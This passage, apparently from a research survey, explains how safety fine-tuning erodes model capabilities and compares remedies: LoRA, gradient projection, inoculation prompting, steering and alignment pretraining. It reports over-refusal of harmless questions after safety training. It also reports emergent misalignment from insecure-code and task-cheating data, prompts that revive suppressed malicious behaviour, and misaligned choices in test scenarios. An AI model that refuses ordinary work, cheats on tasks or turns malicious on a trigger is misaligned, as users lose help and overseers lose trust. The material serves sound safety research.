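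Mou and colleagues ran SFT on the same safety data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and compared the results. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on one test, and scores for general knowledge (MMLU) and competition maths (MATH-500).

| Model | Training | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.05% | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| | full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.22% | 60.4% |
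| | full, safety and general data | 16.25% | 68.84% | 61.4% |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.47% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 18.30% | 54.48% | 45.8% |
| | full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34% | 32.6% |
| | full, safety and general data | 15.30% | 63.41% | 42.0% |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.49% | 45.6% |

On Qwen, LoRA did better than mixing safety and general data on all three measures, so its benefit didn't come only from weakening the training. But more attacks succeeded than after full training on safety data alone. With DPO instead of SFT, LoRA again preserved capability but only reduced the attack success rate on Qwen from 40% to 29%.

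Llama's MMLU score of 9% after full training is far below the 25% that guessing would give, so forgetting alone can't explain it. Mou and colleagues read answers from models trained this way and found that the models often refused harmless questions. LoRA may therefore have helped partly by preventing needless refusals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that LoRA also avoided most of the safety tax in three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and that a rank of 1 was enough. In their simplified mathematical model, the damage to an old skill is roughly proportional to the excess rank divided by the number of dimensions the old skill uses. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is complex. LoRA was no longer effective when they applied it to an instruction-tuned model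 instead of a reasoning model.

Mou and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned too, and LoRA worked on them. Their tests didn't check whether models followed exact instructions, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* checked this with IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.3 before safety training, 51.9 after ordinary SFT and DPO, and 29.4 after the same training with LoRA. Developers can't assume that LoRA protects every skill.

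Training only some of the attention heads also changes less of the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* ranked heads by how strongly safety and capability conflicted in them, then trained only the quarter with the least conflict. Llama's school maths score fell from 87.4% to 77.2% with this method, and to 20.8% when training covered every head. But training a random quarter of the heads gave 75.7%, with slightly better average safety, so most of the benefit for Llama came from training fewer heads. Choosing the right heads mattered more for Qwen, which scored 83.8% with the chosen quarter and 71.4% with a random one.

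### Projecting updates away from old skills

Projection removes only the part of a safety update that would affect another skill. Suppose a model has just two weights. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let the safety gradient be (5, 0) and the maths gradient (−0.6, 0.8). With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary safety step changes the weights by (−0.05, 0). Multiplying this step by each gradient, number by number, and adding the results gives its approximate effect on each loss:

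change in safety loss = −0.05 × 5 = −0.25

change in maths loss = −0.05 × −0.6 = +0.03

The step improves safety and makes maths worse. The overlap between the two gradients is 5 × −0.6 = −3. Since the maths gradient has a length of 1, projection subtracts −3 times that gradient from the safety gradient:

(5, 0) + 3 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.4)

The new step is (−0.032, −0.024). It changes the maths loss by 0.0192 − 0.0192 = 0 and the safety loss by −0.16, which is 64% of the original step's effect on safety. Lengthening the new step to the original step's length would raise this to 80%, the figure Young's formula gives for gradients at this angle.

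The calculation is exact only for very small steps. This kind of projection also removes helpful overlaps. If the maths gradient had been (0.6, 0.8), the ordinary safety step would have improved maths, and projection would have removed that improvement.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies this method to real models. It computes one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples about truthfulness, removes both directions from the safety updates, and recalculates the directions every few steps. One or two hundred examples per skill were enough. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after SFT and DPO.

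| Test | Before | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| AdvGLUE (coping with altered wording) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |

Projection recovered nearly all of the loss in instruction-following without making the model less safe on StrongReject, although MMLU fell slightly further. The paper's summary score, an average of percentage changes on ten tests, rose from 33.98% to 42.74%, but this overstates how broadly the method helped. About 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where Qwen started with so few right answers that a change of 2.5 points counts as 75%. On Llama 3.1 8B, projection also lowered the score on one safety test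 from 59.4 to 45.8.

The method protects only the skills a developer thinks to include. In an experiment with DPO alone, ordinary training cut the SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. Protecting only helpfulness raised it to 1.94, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.17. The score was 3.35 when the researchers recalculated the directions every five steps and 1.50 when they never did, although MMLU was slightly higher without recalculation. The SimpleQA result fits Springer and colleagues' argument that safe directions can change as the weights do.

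Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect each layer's output instead of a loss. They fed 1,000 common-sense, maths and coding examples through a model and recorded the inputs to each layer, which form a matrix K. If a change Δ to the layer's weights W satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on those examples stays the same. If this holds in every layer, so does the model's final output. Real inputs use nearly every direction at least a little, so Niu and colleagues allow changes along directions that the examples barely use. This makes the guarantee approximate.

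They used this with reinforcement learning on safety data. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and none of its seven capability scores dropped by more than 0.04 points. Llama 3 8B lost about three points on a test of general helpfulness. Training without a constraint made the models safe but clearly less capable. An ordinary KL penalty protected capability but severely weakened the safety training, probably because it also pulls answers to dangerous requests back towards those of the starting model.

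Even with this method, Niu and colleagues found a trade-off. Raising the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000 improved capability but made safety worse, because training had fewer directions left to use. They also didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests that only looked dangerous.

### Averaging the weights afterwards

A developer who has already trained a model can recover some capability by averaging its weights from before and after training, as Lin and colleagues did after RLHF and Hu and colleagues did to repair calibration. Averaging takes little compute, but it partly undoes the safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, averaging raised Qwen's IFEval score from 51.9 to 60.4 and lowered its StrongReject score from 95.5 to 73.4.

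### Tying bad behaviour to a label or request

Useful training data sometimes contains behaviour that a developer doesn't want. For example, code from real projects has security flaws, and a model that imitates it may learn carelessness along with programming. Deleting every flawed example could waste a lot of good material.

Developers can instead label the bad examples. In conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues studied in 2023, a developer marks pre-training text as good or bad and later asks the model only for text with the good label. The model still has to predict the bad passages during training, so it learns what scams and insults look like, which helps when it has to recognise a scam or write dialogue for a swindler. It also learns that such passages follow the bad label, which makes it less likely to produce them elsewhere.

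Inoculation prompting applies the idea to fine-tuning. During training, the developer adds an instruction to the prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

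The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.1%. The SFT loss on that opening is 6.9, so training strongly increases the probability of Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the loss is only 0.01, and the model has almost nothing left to learn about which language to use. The capitals are still surprising, so the model still learns to write in capitals.

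The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that make models broadly misaligned: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned these narrow habits, but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The instruction had to describe the behaviour, and a similar one that mentioned writing code but not its flaws didn't help. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a company's real reinforcement learning runs.

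A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a bad behaviour during training, the better it suppresses that behaviour afterwards. Inoculation is therefore unreliable for behaviour that a prompt can't bring out. For example, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher it didn't know, hoping it would learn the French but not the cipher. They asked for the cipher in the training prompts, but the model still learned it.

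### When the request brings it back

A model that has learned to misbehave only on request may do so when a prompt makes that request or resembles it. Tan and colleagues found that several prompts still made their inoculated models misbehave. One was "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for broad misconduct and hadn't appeared in training.

Riché and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant could make it malicious. A harmless sentence about good and evil could have the same effect, as could an instruction with the same grammar as the one used in training.

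The risk is acceptable for a villain's speech, which should be available on request, but not for help with weapons.

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid these triggers by replacing the instruction with a set of LoRA weights. They first trained these weights to produce only the unwanted behaviour, then attached them, frozen, while the model learned from the mixed data, and discarded them afterwards. Because the second stage included no instruction to show the behaviour, the model had no wording to associate with it. The basic version of this method added no accidental triggers in the three experiments where they searched for them, but it also stopped the model from learning the cipher.

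The basic version kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that let the model adjust the strength of the attached weights kept more but brought back some of the triggers. On average across nine experiments, the adapters gave the best combinations of suppression and retention, but the margins of error were too wide to show how large the advantage was.

### Steering towards the bad trait during training

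Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a persona vector in place of an instruction. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as "evil", to the model's activations, then removes it once training ends.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026) compared it with inoculation prompting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers written in capital letters. A perfect method would have taught the model to use capitals without making it malicious. They set both methods to a strength at which the model still learned about half of the capitals. A language model then rated the answers for malice from 0 to 100.

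| Training | Text in capitals | Malice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.4% | 91.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | 54.8% | 31.5 |
| Preventative steering | 50.8% | 37.5 |

Stronger settings of either method nearly eliminated the malice but also blocked the capitals. A developer who wants to teach a model warmth while suppressing flattery could face the same problem, since warmth and flattery may be much harder to separate than capitals and malice.

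Steering worked much better on a model that was already malicious. During further training on malicious answers, steering lowered the rating by 61 points compared with no protection, while inoculation prompting lowered it by less than one point. Grant and colleagues drew each inoculation prompt at random from a set of three. In a milder test, using the same prompt throughout lowered the rating by about five points.

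The two methods also seem to work differently. An inoculation prompt lowers the loss by making malicious text easier to predict. A strong steering vector can raise the loss by pushing the activations past the point that best fits the examples. Training then pulls the model back, away from malice. When Grant and colleagues removed this pull from the updates, steering protected the model less well but still helped, so the pull explains only part of the protection.

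### Using a few good examples

A developer may have a small set of examples of good behaviour but no vector or instruction that captures bad behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to use such a set. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to stop the harmful behaviour from spreading beyond medicine.

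Adding those 300 examples to the training data made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model learned less of its task. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on the examples was among the methods with the best results, as was DPO, but neither removed the trade-off.

Their other experiment shows how a model can learn flattery from harmless data. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversations about greatest common divisors in which every user who suggested an answer was right. The model got better at maths but also agreed more often with users who were wrong, even about medicine and capital cities. The researchers tried to prevent this with examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capitals. Projection worked best, though the results varied a lot between runs. In a further test, only corrections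 about greatest common divisors stopped the model flattering users on that subject. A few good examples may therefore prevent flattery only on similar subjects.

Riché and colleagues found that KL penalties did worst overall in their nine experiments, contrary to Azarbal and colleagues' finding. The difference probably comes from what each team wanted the model to learn. In Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, a method scored well if it kept a habit within one subject. Riché and colleagues wanted a good trait, such as answering in French, to spread to every subject without a bad trait spreading too. A KL penalty on unrelated conversations tends to stop both traits from spreading, so it suits a narrow skill better than a new persona, which has to show up in every conversation.

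### Starting in pre-training

If a model learns how AI assistants behave from its training text, a developer can change that text. *Alignment Pretraining* describes four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model trained with most discussion of AI filtered out. The researchers also wrote millions of stories, articles and papers in which an AI behaves well under pressure. When these made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%.

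Many of the documents described situations close to those in the test, which could have inflated the result. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. The benefit persisted after post-training. When a prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the finished model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model after the same training.

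This doesn't require training a new model from scratch. When the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the finished model's rate was 15%, close to the 13% from adding them throughout.

The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The paper calls this a minimal safety tax, but some individual losses were larger. The score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing would give 50%, fell from 66% to 55% when documents were added throughout training, and to 63% when they were added at the end. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of these differences. The documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on harmful data. The tests of behaviour were simple choices between two actions, so they don't show how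 a larger model would behave during a long task.

Filtering everything unpleasant out of the pre-training data may be a mistake. *Alignment Pretraining* cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that including some toxic text helps a model represent toxicity, which makes the toxicity easier to remove later. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* reports that extra documents about misaligned AI raised the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained without them. The best result still came from documents about good behaviour, many of which describe an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

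### Setting a target for viewpoints

All these methods leave the goal of training as it was. If that goal favours a single answer, a model can keep all its skills and still give everyone the same opinion. Dierking and colleagues therefore add a target for how often each viewpoint should appear. For a question about lowering the voting age, a developer might choose half for and half against. Training then maximises

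average reward − (KL divergence from the starting model ÷ β) − (KL divergence of the viewpoint shares from the target ÷ η)

A smaller η enforces the target more strictly. The best solution has a simple form. If α = β ÷ (β + η), then

new odds = (odds under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target odds)^α

Suppose ordinary RLHF would make 95% of the answers favour a lower voting age, which is odds of 19 to 1. If η equals β, α is 0.5 and the share falls to 81%. If η is one-ninth of β, α is 0.9 and the share falls to 57%.

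Dierking and colleagues prove that this changes only each viewpoint's share of the answers. Within a viewpoint, the relative odds of different answers stay the same as under ordinary RLHF. If RLHF has made rude arguments for a lower voting age a thousand times rarer than polite ones, that ratio doesn't change. In theory, a developer can therefore bring back a missing opinion without bringing back bad ways of expressing it.

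The target also stops a viewpoint from vanishing under heavy training. Suppose the two sides start out equal, and the best answer on one side earns 0.1 more reward than the best on the other. With an even target and η at 10, the lower-scoring side's share never falls below about 27%, however large β gets. With η at 50, it could fall to 0.7%, so a loose target gives little protection.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, is less precise. One language model decides which prompts raise the issue, and another rates where each answer falls between the two sides. Training compares the target with the pooled ratings from all those prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt separately would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet an even target by always favouring one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, in which case every user who asked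 about the voting age would get the same opinion.

In a preliminary test, Dierking and colleagues rewarded an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for favouring one side of one cultural dimension while setting a target for another. In both settings they tried, the model moved towards the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. They haven't yet tested whether this method preserves steerability, which their recognition training restored in a separate experiment. Someone also has to choose the target shares, and people who disagree about an issue such as the voting age may also disagree about those shares.

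### Asking for several answers at once

Users can ask for more than one answer, even though they can't change how a company trained its model. In verbalized sampling, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper of that name, the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. If the user asks for one joke about coffee, the most typical reply is a familiar joke, which training may have made even more likely. Asking for five jokes instead makes a list the most typical reply, and a good list contains different jokes.

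This method works in an ordinary chat window, without access to the weights. But it makes replies longer, and it doesn't help people who don't know to ask for it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that the stated probabilities may also be wrong, particularly on questions that divide people. Those are often the questions where a user most wants to see a range of answers.

The table lists remedies that have reduced each cost in experiments.

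| Cost | Remedies with evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | Mixing in general data, low-rank updates, projection, weight averaging, safety examples in the model's own words | Often a smaller gain in safety |
| Needless refusals | Training on harmless requests that look harmful | Slightly less safety, and many refusals remain |
| Lost variety | Spectrum Tuning, or reinforcement learning only on problems the model still fails | Weaker general performance with Spectrum Tuning; the other method needs answers a program can check |
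| Lost flexibility | Recognition training, Spectrum Tuning | Little testing outside multiple-choice and prediction tasks |
| One-sided default opinions | Stance-distribution matching | Only a preliminary test |
| Overconfidence | Blending the weights with the base model's | Worse instruction-following and more toxic text |
| Flattery | A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs | Needs a reliable detector of agreement |
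| Bad traits that spread from training data | Inoculation prompting, inoculation adapters, preventative steering | Can block good traits; some prompts can revive the bad ones |
| Misaligned choices in test scenarios | Documents about well-behaved AI in pre-training | Lower scores on some capability tests |
| A persona that drifts or breaks | Activation capping, training on the model's own reflections | Unknown effect of capping on fiction; reflections make bad characters robust too |
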